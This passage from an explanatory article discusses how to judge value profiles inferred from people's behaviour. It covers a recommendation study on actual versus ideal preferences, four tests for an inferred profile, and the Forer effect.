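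The logs also left out much of people's lives. One man texted his friends but phoned his father about anything important. In another person's log, language that seemed threatening and religious turned out to be a joke about the film *The Exorcist*.

### Recommending what people would ideally choose

We can also judge an inferred profile by whether people are glad of what a system does with it. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested this for news articles. They first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each article, and how much they would ideally want to. Someone might ideally want to read personal finance tips but actually want to read about a celebrity paternity scandal.

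The researchers trained models to predict both kinds of preference from how likely a person said they were to read other articles now or save them for later. They then gave 6,488 new people one recommendation each, based on predicted actual preferences, on predicted ideal preferences, or on chance. For 2,504 people in the first two groups, the two kinds of prediction pointed to different articles:

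| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

A platform that measured only clicks or enjoyment would have chosen articles that matched people's actual preferences, but people said they were better off with articles that matched their ideal ones. However, each person read only one article and had no choice about reading it. People may also say that finance tips did them good because saying so sounds more respectable. The "actual" preferences were also what people said they wanted, so the experiment did not compare ideals with a record of behaviour.

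It also shows how generic an inferred ideal can be. In the data from the original 898 people, articles chosen by personal prediction scored 6.6 points higher (out of 100) on actual preferences than the article that was most popular overall. On ideal preferences, they scored only 3.2 points higher. People's ideals may be more alike than their actual wants, or just harder to predict individually.

### Four tests for a value profile

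Suppose an assistant concludes that a user always books the cheapest flight because they value thrift, not just because they are short of money. A builder can test a conclusion like this in four ways.

The most direct check is to predict choices that were not used to build the profile, in a situation where the rival explanation predicts something different. A user who books cheap flights may value thrift or may simply lack money, and more cheap flights at the user's own expense would fit both explanations. If the user also picks the cheapest flight when an employer is paying, lack of money is a poor explanation. A correct prediction shows that the inference carries over to the new situation, but behaviour alone cannot establish the motive, since the user may want to impress the employer. Value Faces used new conversations from the same relationships, which is an easier test than predicting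 how someone will behave in a relationship the system has not seen.

Another test is to compare the profile with what the person said about their preferences and values before seeing it. If the two match, the profile agrees with the person's view of themselves and did not influence it, though that view may still be flattering or out of date.

The profile should also do better than a generic one. In this invented example, the ratings are on the questionnaire's scale:

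| Value | Inferred profile | Average person | This person's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Security | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Power | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The inferred profile has a high correlation with the person's answers, 0.89. But the average person's profile correlates with them equally well, because this person, like most people, puts kindness to family and friends well above power. The inferred profile misses how much this person cares about security, which is what makes them unusual. A correlation such as the 0.58 for Day's conversations is therefore hard to interpret without the average person's profile for comparison. A profile that correlates better than the average one contains some information about this particular person.

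It takes many choices to show that an inferred profile predicts one person better than a generic profile does. Suppose the inferred profile correctly predicts 14 of 20 choices between two options, and the generic profile predicts 12. If they disagree on eight of the choices and the inferred profile is right about five of those, guessing would get five or more of the eight right 36% of the time. A builder will rarely have enough data on one user to rule out luck, so it is more practical to test the method on many people and then ask each user about the inferences that matter most.

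The last test is to ask the person whether the profile describes them. If they endorse a value, they at least accept it as a description of themselves, which no prediction can establish. But people readily accept vague, flattering descriptions, a tendency psychologists call the Forer effect. In 1948 Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch, telling them that each sketch was individual. On average, they rated it as very accurate.

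Yun and colleagues found something similar, though weaker. Participants rated answers a language model had written on their behalf, without knowing what each answer was based on. On a scale from 0% ("not like me at all") to 100% ("very much like me"), answers based on their conversations scored 77%. Answers based on randomly chosen values still scored 51%, and some participants said these were nice or general enough to fit anyone. The ratings also didn't separate an answer's content from its tone, so a model could score well by copying someone's tone.

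A person's endorsement of their inferred profile is more informative if they have to pick it out from a set that includes a generic profile and another user's. Specific statements also help, especially unflattering ones. People can easily reject "You would turn down a better-paid job to avoid moving house" if it is wrong, but "You care about the people close to you" will please nearly everyone. The person should answer before reading the system's reasons, so that a fluent explanation can't persuade them.

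The tests may give different results. If a profile predicts someone's choices but the person rejects it, a system can use it to forecast what they will do, but shouldn't treat it as what they want. If the person endorses a value that predicts their choices badly, they may aspire to it. An assistant could still use that value to make suggestions if the person wants help living up to it, but shouldn't assume they already do.
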